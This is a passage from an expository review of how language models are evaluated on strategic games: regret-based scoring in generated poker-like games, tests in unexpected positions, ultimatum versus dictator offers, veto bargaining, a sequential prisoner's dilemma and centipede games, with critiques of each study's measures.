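Scores on these items soon approached the maximum. When the prompt asked for an answer without any working, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 30 percent completely right and GPT-4o got 52 percent. Two newer models, o3-mini and Qwen3-32B, got 93 and 99 percent. Much of the gain probably came from working through the problems, since the newer models can reason before they answer, and GPT-4o reached 80 percent when told to think step by step. Some models, including o3-mini, did worse when the same games were presented as stories about shopkeepers and other characters. Errors in the stories may partly explain this,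 because one character's listed preferences in the published sample contradict the payoff table.

A near-perfect score here is little evidence of how well a model plays as first mover. Of the 144 games, 108 have exactly one equilibrium and a dominant action for at least one player, so a model can solve them by finding that action and then the best reply to it. The items also concern simultaneous play. The same method applied to the Up/Down table gives Up and Left, which is the wrong answer for a leader whose move the follower can see.

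In the benchmark's "sequential form", the model just plays several unrelated games in a row. The nested form is closer to a first-mover test, because the model must accept a worse result in one game to get the best result in a second, more important one. Wang and colleagues tested the nested form on only four models, with 20 runs per configuration, and call the results "relatively reasonable".

### Regret at each decision

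In a solved game, the value of an action is the payoff it leads to if both players choose their best actions from then on. Regret is the difference between the value of the best action and the value of the action chosen. It measures how large each mistake is, which a count of right answers doesn't show.

Suppose Alice and Bob play A, D, H. Alice's first move has no regret, because A is worth 4 to her and B only 2. Bob's move has a regret of 1, because C was worth 3 to him and D only 2. Alice's last move has a regret of 3, because she took 3 when she could have had 6. Bob ends the game with 6, twice what he would have got from the correct move. A test that counted winnings would reward him for a mistake that helped him only because Alice then made a larger one.

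Bob may have had a reason to choose D, just as a leader may play Up because the follower may err. D is his better choice if he thinks the chance of H is above one quarter, but it still counts as an error when regret is calculated assuming ideal play by Alice.

When players hold hidden cards, the value of an action is an average over the cards the opponent might hold and the actions both players might take later. Only the smallest games can be worked out by hand, so researchers solve the game with a program and then look up the regret of each action.

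### New games from a generator

Models eventually master a fixed set of games, and the solutions may be in their training data. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates new two-player card games with betting. Its program randomly chooses the deck, hand sizes, betting order, scoring rules and extras such as auctions, then assembles a rulebook. It discarded games that failed basic checks, such as those in which one seat won more than 65 percent of the decided deals when both players moved at random. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another.

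One of the 50 games uses eight cards: the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips in the pot. Between two rounds of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. The higher total wins, but each king subtracts three points and a pair of jacks adds three. This game is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

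Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and the other three played in September. In each match, two models played a single deal twice, swapping seats the second time. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who their opponent was.

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly and one with a negligible error. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (95 percent interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

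A model can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses Rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. Measuring regret doesn't reveal this predictability either, because where the equilibrium mixes several actions, each of them has zero regret, even if a model always picks the same one.

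The researchers also calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. GPT-6 Astra, one of the September models, made 99.1 percent of its decisions with zero regret. When the games were divided into thirds by difficulty, its share was at least 98.6 percent in each third. For the frontier models as a group, the share fell from 98 percent in the easiest third to 93 percent in the hardest, and for the weakest models it fell from 89 to 69 percent. The researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third because the others were too large to solve on one machine.

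Astra's result is excellent, but even the weakest models scored 89 percent, which suggests that many of the decisions were easy. Many also had more than one right answer. When Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed in a solved game, both of their moves were optimal 83 percent of the time. The games were also short. Astra made 3,809 moves in 1,380 matches, or fewer than three per match.

To measure how much models lose by being predictable, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium strategy randomizes. Like the models in Foster's study of matching pennies, these did not randomize properly, and Astra varied its answer at only 9 percent of the points. In these games, at least, the resulting losses were small. An opponent who knew the model's habits at these points could gain about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra, 0.06 on average from the top models,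 and 0.13 from the weakest.

### Games that separated the models

Across all 50 games, the ratings ran from 0.72 chips per game above average for Astra to 2.56 below average for Llama 3.3 70B. The top four were too close to rank with confidence. The differences were much larger in some games than in others. To find out why, Shadarevian and colleagues measured five features of each game in simulations without language models.

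The most informative feature was a measure called temporal contingency. At each decision, the simulation tries every available action with many different hidden cards and ways of playing the rest of the deal. The score is zero if betting always earns two chips more than checking, and high if betting is better in some continuations and worse in others. Formally, the score is the share of payoff variation that comes from the interaction between the action and everything else.

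The gap between the top six models and the bottom three was 1.89 chips per game larger in the third of the games with the highest scores than in the third with the lowest. It also grew with the number of different situations a player could face, by 1.73 chips.

The best models may look further ahead, but temporal contingency also reflects plain uncertainty about hidden cards, as the paper acknowledges. A game in which a player makes one guess about a hidden coin flip requires no planning, yet it gets the maximum temporal contingency score of one. Higher stakes also explain part of the wider spread. On the eight games that a combination of the five features marks as hardest, the gap between the best and worst model was 1.7 times the gap over all 50 games, but only 1.35 times after the researchers adjusted for payoff size.

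The gap shrank in games where the best action depended more on who the opponent was, but this dependence was weak in all 50 games. In the simulations, knowing which opponent a player faced barely helped at a typical decision.

A side experiment came closer to testing anticipation. Three models wrote programs that encoded complete strategies for 20 games, and other models played against those programs. The prompt included the opponent's program in one condition but not in the other. For five solved games, the researchers could score each model's play from 0, the worst possible response to the program, to 1, the best.

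| Model | Program shown | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models played close to the best response when they were told how the opponent would behave, but Llama did not use that information in these five games. Giving the models this information is similar to telling the leader in the Up/Down game how often the follower errs.

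### Positions that good play never reaches

The regret figures above come from ordinary play, but subgame perfection also covers positions that ordinary play doesn't reach. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), a November study that scored models at every decision, included a test of play in unexpected positions. The models were Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. All three are small, non-reasoning models. They played five standard games with hidden information, including Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single bet, and the longer Leduc poker. The main runs contain about 1.2 million model decisions.

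Kingston and colleagues tested sequential rationality, which extends subgame perfection to games with hidden information, by using scripted opening moves to bring the model to a position that a nearly exact equilibrium strategy almost never reaches. The model then played on by itself. They compared its probability of choosing each action with that of a reference strategy, which is the equilibrium strategy with a small chance of random moves added so that every position has a target. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, so 0 means identical play and 1 means no overlap. The baseline is a player who picks at random.

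| Game | Random player | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.381 | unclear | 0.321 | 0.516 |
| Leduc poker | 0.452 | unclear | 0.542 | unclear |
| Liar's Dice | 0.557 | 0.107 | 0.860 | 0.158 |

"Unclear" means the result could not be distinguished from random play. Three of the nine results are better than random and three are worse. The other two games were excluded because the reference strategy also plays randomly at the relevant positions.

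These distances can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose the reference strategy bets 70 percent of the time and checks 30 percent. A model that always bets is 0.3 away from it, while a player who tosses a coin is 0.2 away. But if the equilibrium mixes the two actions because they are equally good, always betting has no regret. The researchers make the same point and report that the chosen action was within 0.01 payoff units of the best in 80 percent of Kuhn poker decisions and 87 percent of Leduc poker decisions across all the main runs.

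The distances can also overstate a model's ability. OLMo beat the random player in Kuhn poker, but in the main runs it took the same action whatever its card or the earlier betting. Its good score may come more from a lucky habit than from reasoning about the position. The habit disappeared when the researchers made the model's choice of words slightly more random.

Regret gives a clearer ranking. The study compared each model's regret with the random player's in 20 combinations of game and opponent. Qwen did better than the random player in 16 and repeated a single policy in the other four, so those four could not be tested statistically. Mistral did better in 12 and worse in two. OLMo did better in nine and worse in seven. These figures cover ordinary play as well as unexpected positions, so they don't isolate how the models handle unexpected positions, but they do measure how much payoff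 the models lost through mistakes.

### How a model can find the right move

A model can find a zero-regret move by calculating, by remembering or by following a rule of thumb. It is very unlikely to remember the solution to a generated game, but it may still remember how to play poker. If frontier models succeeded mainly by remembering poker, their lead should be largest in the games most like it. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the lead instead grew with distance from Kuhn and Leduc poker, though this effect vanished after they accounted for the five features. The ranking also carried over to six new games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. Recall is a more serious concern for Kingston and colleagues' games because they are all well known.

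Rules of thumb are harder to exclude. More than half of the weakest models' deficit came from deals in which they held weak hands, and the error that lost them the most was calling a bet with a weak hand. A model that followed the rule "fold bad hands" would avoid much of that loss without thinking about the opponent's next move.

A leader can correctly calculate how to play against an ideal follower and still lose chips if the actual follower doesn't play well. In one of the generated games, there are three cards and both players know who holds the queen. The other player has the jack or the king and may bet. In equilibrium, this player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. Astra worked this out and bluffed, but Llama called every time, and Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra could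 not have known that it was playing Llama, so this is hardly a failure of reasoning.

In the same game, a follower can have zero regret and still choose badly against its actual opponents. With the queen, GPT-5.4 folded and DeepSeek V3.1 called, and both choices have zero regret because they are equally good at equilibrium. In the tournament, however, the player who bet almost always held the king, so folding was much better.

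Nearly all the games in these two studies involve hidden cards, dice or moves. A player has to estimate odds, draw conclusions from bets, avoid giving its own hand away and think about how opponents will reply. A model with a low score may be bad at any of these. A leader in the Up/Down game only has to think about how its opponent will reply.

Even with better scoring, the solved games in both studies couldn't test whether models use commitment to their advantage, because all of them are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that a player gains nothing by committing to a strategy in advance, even a mixed one, compared with playing the equilibrium. Astra's 99.1 percent therefore comes entirely from games in which commitment has no value. Commitment can matter in the market and the negotiation, but there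 the researchers ranked the models by their play against each other, without a solved game for comparison.

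## Comparing offers that can and cannot be refused

The ultimatum game is not zero-sum, because both players lose if the responder refuses the offer. Removing the responder's power to refuse turns it into a dictator game, so an experimenter can have a model play both games and compare how much it gives in each. If the model gives 20 of 100 rupees as dictator and offers 45 as proposer, the difference of 25 estimates how much the threat of refusal raised the offer.

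Subtracting the dictator gift from the proposer's offer assumes that the model is equally generous in both games and that the prompts differ only in the power to refuse. The dictator gift must also be small enough to leave room for an increase. Suppose three proposers all expect the responder to refuse anything below 40 and accept anything from 40 up. They would give 0, 30 and 50 as dictators, and they offer 40, 40 and 50 as proposers, so their differences are 40, 10 and 0. A generous model can therefore score zero even if it anticipates the responder's reply correctly.

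A negative difference, where the model offers less when the responder can refuse, is more surprising than a positive one. Let *u*(*s*) be the value that the proposer places on giving up a share *s*, including any value it places on kindness, and let the outcome in which nobody gets anything have value 0. Let *A*(*s*) be the probability that the responder accepts. A dictator picks the share *g* that maximizes *u*(*s*), and a proposer picks the share that maximizes *A*(*s*) × *u*(*s*). Any share below *g* has a lower *u*, and if responders accept large offers at least as readily as small ones, its *A* is no higher. So a proposer who fits the assumptions never offers less than *g*. If a model does, either an assumption has failed or the model has made a mistake.

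### Ten models in both games

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc ran this comparison on ten models between February 2025 and January 2026 for *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026). They used five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees and told the model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees. They queried each model 150 times in each of the 20 conditions, for a total of 3,000 queries per model. The table shows the ultimatum offer minus the dictator gift, in percentage points of the stake, calculated from their published averages.

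| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.2 | +18.2 | +19.1 | +15.4 | −5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | +4.0 | +5.8 | +29.9 | +15.1 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +6.2 | +2.8 | +4.3 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +10.4 | +11.9 | +11.8 | +23.8 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +18.3 | +26.9 | +6.4 | +13.0 | +12.9 |
| GPT-4 | −32.3 | −30.1 | −17.6 | −22.3 | −29.2 |
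| GPT-4o | −12.8 | −10.6 | −5.4 | −18.7 | −9.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.4 | −13.1 | −11.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | −20.4 | −46.5 | −11.9 | −44.3 | −24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −11.5 | −10.0 | +20.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |

GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 offered more at every stake when the other player could refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so at every stake except the highest. The other five models generally gave more when the other player could not refuse. The exceptions were Sonnet 4.5 at 2,000 rupees and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 20 rupees, where the difference was very small.

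Some of the model names are uncertain. The identifiers in the appendix are for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the names in the text are GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. "Sonnet 5.5" also appears once in the paper in place of Sonnet 4.5, the model tested.

Newer models did somewhat better. Three of the four models that Polachek and colleagues tested from November 2025 onward reacted to the threat in the right direction, compared with two of the six they tested earlier. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reacted in the opposite direction from their predecessors. But the improvement was not steady, since GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly reacted in the right direction and GPT-4 did not.

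The size of a difference is much harder to interpret than its sign. GPT-5.1's ultimatum offers stayed between 42 and 50 percent at all five stakes, while its dictator gifts fell from 46 percent to 13 and then rose to 47. The difference jumped to 29.9 points at 2,000 rupees almost entirely because the gift was smaller. GPT-5.1 may have become more selfish at that stake, but there is no sign that the risk of refusal influenced it more.

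Hundreds of identical answers to one prompt show very precisely what a model does with that prompt, but they don't help much in predicting whether it would do the same after a small change in wording. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 gave 20 percent in all 300 of its dictator game answers and offered 40 percent in all 300 of its ultimatum game answers. At 200 rupees, it always gave 50 percent and always offered 40 percent.

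### What else differed between the prompts

GPT-4 gave away about 49 percent as dictator and offered about 22 percent as proposer, so it did distinguish the two games, although Polachek and colleagues interpret the negative differences as a failure to do so. Fear of refusal cannot explain why GPT-4 offered less when the offer could be refused.

The wording of the prompts may explain this. Polachek and colleagues adapted them from a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where the instructions deliberately encouraged low offers. Both prompts describe the selfish strategy, but the ultimatum prompt does so at greater length. It says that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer facing such a responder should therefore offer as little as possible. The dictator prompt says only that the smallest gift leaves the model with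 the most money. It also mentions that the receiver's earnings depend on the model's decision, which may encourage giving. A model that just follows the instructions could easily offer less in the ultimatum game.

The prompt's wording also affected the offers. Both prompts open by asking the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, Polachek and colleagues repeated that request near the end. Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 percentage points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, while Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7. Kimi's increase is larger than nearly every difference in the table, although the responder's power had not changed.

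Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, studied this sensitivity to wording. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games without changing the payoffs, and gave them to GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models. For each game, they fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs to some of the descriptions, and compared it with a formula fitted to a held-out description. Their measure of dependence on wording is 0 if the two formulas describe the model's behaviour equally well, and can rise to 1. It averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the ultimatum game's score by 0.09.

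The ultimatum game and the dictator game are among the games most sensitive to irrelevant wording, so one prompt for each is not enough. An evaluator should write perhaps 20 matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the sentences about refusal and give no advice on how to play.

### A one-rupee offer

DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was 1 rupee. If the prompt is read literally, this is correct play against a responder who only wants money, but it is risky against people. Suppose an offer of 1 rupee out of 100 is refused with probability *r*, while everyone accepts 40. The proposer earns 99(1 − *r*) on average from the small offer and 60 from the large one, so the small offer is better only if *r* is below about 39 percent. Polachek and colleagues note that people often refuse offers below 20 percent of the total.

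In the two published samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, both for a stake of 20 rupees, the model stated that people often reject offers below a fifth of the stake, alternated between relying on that and following the prompt's advice, and leaned towards offering 5. Its small positive differences therefore probably reflect two predictions, one about an ideal responder and one about a human.

Raising the stakes is another way to test for anticipation. In Andersen and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to refuse a low share when more money was at stake, and proposers reduced their average offer from 24 percent at 20 rupees to 12 percent at 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offers each time the stakes rose, from 6 percent to nothing. This is weaker evidence of anticipation because the same model often gave more when nobody could refuse. Most models also offered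 less when they started with 493 rupees, but starting with this money made no significant difference to the human proposers' offers.

### Changing who proposes and who responds

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) kept the responder's power to refuse and varied the players. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They used stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 and repeated each combination 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the lowest share a responder should accept.

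| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Every model offered more, on average, than it would have demanded. Not knowing the responder's threshold justifies some caution, but it is hard to justify giving away two thirds of the money. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, recommended keeping $1 of $10 and offering $9 so that the AI would be likely to accept. Mistral did consider the AI's reply, but its assumption was very pessimistic, because a certain $1 beats proposing an even split only if the AI has less than a 20 percent chance of accepting $5.

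Offers vary widely around the averages. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that at a stake of $10, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent to another AI when playing for itself, but only about 20 percent when advising a person. The responder could refuse in both cases, so the threat of refusal can't explain the 72-point gap. Perhaps a model playing for itself has no use for the money. The advice prompt, unlike the other, also introduced the task as "an economic problem", which may have prompted textbook answers.

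DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini, Mistral and the small Llama offered more to human responders than to AI ones, and Gemma offered less. A larger offer to a person might reflect a correct prediction that people are more likely to refuse, or greater generosity towards them. Araujo and Uhlig had no dictator condition, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer. Adding one, with human and AI recipients, would help separate these explanations.

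### Counting the money left behind

Araujo and Uhlig also calculate the forgone payoff, which is the percentage of the best possible payoff that the proposer fails to earn. They assume that the responder accepts only offers at or above a fixed threshold, so the proposer earns the most by offering exactly the threshold. With $100 to split and a threshold of 25 percent, the best payoff is $75. A proposer who offers $40 keeps $60 and forgoes 20 percent of the best payoff. A proposer who offers $24 gets nothing and forgoes 100 percent.

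They set the threshold at 25 percent for human responders and, for AI responders, at the average minimum the same model had named in the matching situation. By this measure, GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, gave up about 8 percent of the best payoff against an AI and 60 percent against a person. Llama 3.3 70B gave up about 96 percent against either.

The Llama result holds under almost any refusal threshold, because a proposer who gives away nearly everything can't earn much. GPT-5 mini's 60 percent is much less robust. Its offers to people averaged roughly 18 percent, so the score depends heavily on whether people refuse offers between 18 and 25 percent.

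Real people also have different thresholds. If half of them accept $25 and all of them accept $40, offering $25 earns $37.50 on average and offering $40 earns $60. The measure would still give the $25 offer a perfect score and count the $40 offer as a 20 percent loss.

A fixed cutoff causes an even odder result when the responder is an AI. GPT-5 mini gave up 96 percent when it advised a person facing an AI, although the minimum it had named for this situation averaged less than 1 percent of the stake. Its failed offers must have missed the cutoff by less than one percentage point, and a responder that cared only about money would have accepted any of them above zero.

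A model's stated minimum may also poorly predict how a copy of it would respond. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave twelve small open-weight models a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, and recorded which ones they refused. Responders got nothing for refusing in the ordinary version but 40 points in the other, where they should therefore have refused anything less. Only a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did this reliably. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted 40 and above.

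Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Gemma 2 9B refused nearly everything in the ordinary version, although its own average offer as proposer was 22, so two copies of Gemma would usually have earned nothing. A proposer that predicts its opponent's reply from what it would do itself can therefore be badly wrong, and so can an evaluator who scores the proposer that way. Scoring offers against the responder's measured replies, as in the proposed Up/Down test, would avoid both assumptions.

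### Kindness and thinking about the responder

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a preference for sharing affects ultimatum offers. It identifies a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B that separates generous from selfish dictator choices. Strengthening this pattern increased the model's dictator gifts and its ultimatum offers, and weakening it reduced both. These changes had almost no effect on numerical puzzles with no social content.

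This supports the idea that both games share a component that the subtraction should remove. But strengthening the pattern also raised the minimum offer the model would accept as responder. A purely kind responder would have accepted lower offers, so the pattern may reflect a preference for equal splits more than kindness. Llama also gave away 46 percent as dictator without any intervention, which left very little room for the threat of refusal to increase its offers.

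Prompting a model to anticipate the other player might make it do so more. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, tried prompts based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games over $10, with up to five rounds of offers. Each player had instructions to be greedy, fair or selfless. The prompts called for reasoning about the model itself, the other player or both, for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, or for no reasoning.

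Proposers that reasoned about the other player came closest to the shares that Yadav and colleagues expected from people with the assigned character. Their average deviation was 0.16 lower than that of proposers using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Proposers with no reasoning prompt also deviated 0.14 less than the step-by-step group, so reasoning about the responder improved on no prompt by only about 0.02. Most effects of the reasoning prompts also disappeared in a statistical check that allowed for similarities between related games.

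The outcome measure is also a problem because it ignores whether the responder would accept the offer. A greedy proposer scored well if its opening offer kept at least 70 percent of the money. A model could get closer to that norm by playing the greedy role more faithfully, without predicting the reply any better.

### A sequential prisoner's dilemma from 2023

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move, and asked the models what reply they expected. The prompts described a human opponent, and the human results came from an earlier study of the same game. The first mover's payoff is listed first.

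| | Second mover cooperates | Second mover defects |
|---|---|---|
| First mover cooperates | 30, 30 | 5, 50 |
| First mover defects | 50, 5 | 10, 10 |

A second mover who only wants money defects either way, so a first mover with the same goal who expects this should defect too. Cooperating first earns at least as much on average as defecting only if the second mover's chance of cooperating in response is at least 0.2 plus 1.6 times their chance of cooperating after a defection.

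| | Cooperated as first mover | Expected cooperation after cooperating | Expected cooperation after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 59% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 65% | 59% |
| Humans | 56% | 49% | 20% |

Given GPT-4's average predictions of how second movers would respond, a first mover interested only in money would earn more by defecting (about 34 points) than by cooperating (about 21). GPT-4 still cooperated at a high rate, so its predictions don't support the idea that it was trying to encourage cooperation in return. Human second movers actually cooperated 47 percent of the time after cooperation and 16 percent after defection. At those rates, cooperating earns 16.75 points on average and defecting earns 16.4, so GPT-4's usual move was slightly better against real people.

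As second mover, GPT-4 had no reply left to influence, much as in a dictator game, yet it cooperated 93 percent of the time after the first mover cooperated and 68.5 percent of the time after the first mover defected. This suggests concern for the other player's payoff, which could also explain GPT-4's choices as first mover. Bauer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a formula that weighs both players' payoffs and fits 97 percent of GPT-4's responses. That fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula also fits 72.5 percent of randomly generated responses.

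GPT-4's choices depended to some extent on its predictions. For every ten-point increase in its confidence that the other player would return cooperation, it was nine points more likely to cooperate. GPT-3.5 showed no significant link between its predictions and its choices.

### A veto with known payoffs

Much of the trouble with ultimatum offers comes from not knowing what the responder considers fair. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reduces this problem by giving the players a clear reason to accept or refuse. Each of three representatives has instructions to get the most for its own group. One chooses a plan, and all three vote on it. If the vote must be unanimous, one vote against the plan leaves every group with a fallback payoff. The study appeared in November 2026 but used older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B.

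In one game, the second group's representative had publicly asked for Plan 1.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan 2 | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

Qwen chose Plan 2, under which the second group would have lost nine points. That group's representative voted no, and the proposer got 41 points. Plan 4 would have left all three groups better off than the fallback and given the proposer 57, so the regret was 16 points.

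In 60 games of this kind, Qwen proposed a plan that benefited everyone only six times, while picking plans at random would have done so about 30 times. Only two of those six plans were the best for the proposer among the plans every voter had reason to accept. When the prompt also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, Qwen proposed a plan that benefited everyone 31 times, and 14 of those plans were the best for the proposer among the ones every voter had reason to accept.

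The voters were copies of the same model as the proposer, and they voted according to their payoffs. Across both versions of the prompt, all 37 plans that helped everyone passed, and the group that stood to lose voted against each of the other 83. Qwen could work out the right vote when it was the voter, but its proposals rarely took that vote into account.

Ali also had GPT-4.1 play 12 games with conflicting interests under both majority rule and unanimity, twice under each rule. This is close to the ultimatum-dictator comparison because the payoffs stay the same and only the power to block a plan changes. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 votes approved a new plan, always at one group's expense. Under unanimity, the proposer offered the one plan that helped everyone in only two of 24 votes, and no other new plan passed. In a follow-up without votes, Ali replayed the 12 unanimity games that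 included the players' earlier messages. GPT-4.1 proposed the plan that helped everyone once with the standard instructions, and nine times when the prompt gave the number of groups that would gain and included an instruction to assume that each group would vote for a gain and against a loss.

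## Centipede and alternating-offers games

A leader in the ultimatum game has to foresee only one reply, whereas each player in a centipede game has to work out what the other will do next, what it would do itself after that, and so on to the last move. It is still hard to tell from the results how far ahead a model thinks, because a player who takes the money at once and a player who passes may both be anticipating correctly.

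### When passing pays

McKelvey and Palfrey tested the game on students in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Each pass doubled two piles of money and let the other player choose whether to take the larger one. The amounts for the four-move version come from *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's research magazine, Engineering & Science.

| Turn | Who can take | First player gets | Second player gets |
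|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Second player | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | First player | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Second player | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Under backward induction, the first player again takes at once. At turn 4, the second player would take $3.20, because passing earns $1.60. Expecting that, the first player would take $1.60 at turn 3. By the same reasoning, the second player would take $0.80 at turn 2, and the first player takes $0.40 at turn 1.

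As Rosenthal argued, though, passing can be sensible if the other player might pass too. If the first player passes once and plans to take at turn 3, they earn $1.60 if the second player passes and 20 cents otherwise. On average, this beats taking a sure 40 cents whenever the chance of a pass is above one in seven. The same threshold applies at turns 2 and 3.

Most of the students passed at first. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, an online teaching page, the first player took on the first move in 7 percent of the four-move games, 1 percent of the six-move games and 15 percent of the games with higher stakes. Only one of the 138 students took at every opportunity, while nine passed even on the last turn, where passing halved their own payoff.

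McKelvey and Palfrey explain passing by supposing that players believe a few of their opponents are altruists. A selfish player can then gain by passing early to look like one, which makes passing much more common than it would be if only real altruists passed. But altruism cannot fully explain passing, because people also often passed in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, where passing did not increase the total. Engineering & Science reports that over half of those games went past the first move, although the money began evenly divided. McKelvey, Palfrey and their student Mark Fey then built a model without altruists, in which players sometimes make mistakes and know that others do too.

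### One game with two endings

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, had people play a six-node game with one of two endings. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at each node, and whoever takes gets three quarters of it. If Player B passes at node 6, both players get nothing in the zero-end version and half the pot each in the fair-end version.

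The last column below shows how likely the other player must be to pass at the next node for passing now to earn more, on average, than taking now. The calculation is for a player who wants only money and plans to take at its next turn.

| Node | Who can take | A gets | B gets | Passing pays if the chance of a pass next is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 | 14% |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 | 33% |
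| 3 | A | 90 | 30 | 45% |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 | 54% |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 | never |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 | never |

Half the pot is less than both the 150 that A can take at node 5 and the 180 that B can take at node 6. Backward induction therefore leads to taking at node 1 in both versions.

The researchers recruited 326 participants online, and each played two rounds with different partners. The next table shows the share of games that ended at each node, as estimated by a statistical model fitted to both rounds.

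| Game ended at | Zero-end | Fair-end |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 20% | 22% |
| Node 2 | 26% | 19% |
| Node 3 | 26% | 11% |
| Node 4 | 16% | 10% |
| Node 5 | 7% | 10% |
| Node 6 | 4% | 3% |
| Nobody took | 1% | 25% |

Against these people, a first player who took at node 1 gave up points. In the zero-end version, passing once and taking at node 3 would have earned about 67 points on average, compared with 30 from taking at node 1. Passing again at node 3 would have earned about 87, slightly less than the 90 from taking there. In the fair-end version, that second pass would have earned about 128, so the first player should have waited until node 5.

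People seem to have learned some of this, since the share of fair-end games that ended at node 1 fell from 30 percent in the first round to 15 percent in the second. Concern for others also mattered: participants who gave more away in a separate task tended to reach later nodes. Scores on a short test of careful thinking did not predict how far a game went, which counts against the idea that people pass because they can't work the game out.

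### Eight models at six nodes

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight language models with the same payoffs. They asked each model for a decision at every node, using a separate prompt that described the passes leading there. They switched off the models' reasoning and read the probability of taking from the probabilities each model gave its possible first words. The prompts asked the model either to act as a participant or to predict, as an expert, what a participant would do.

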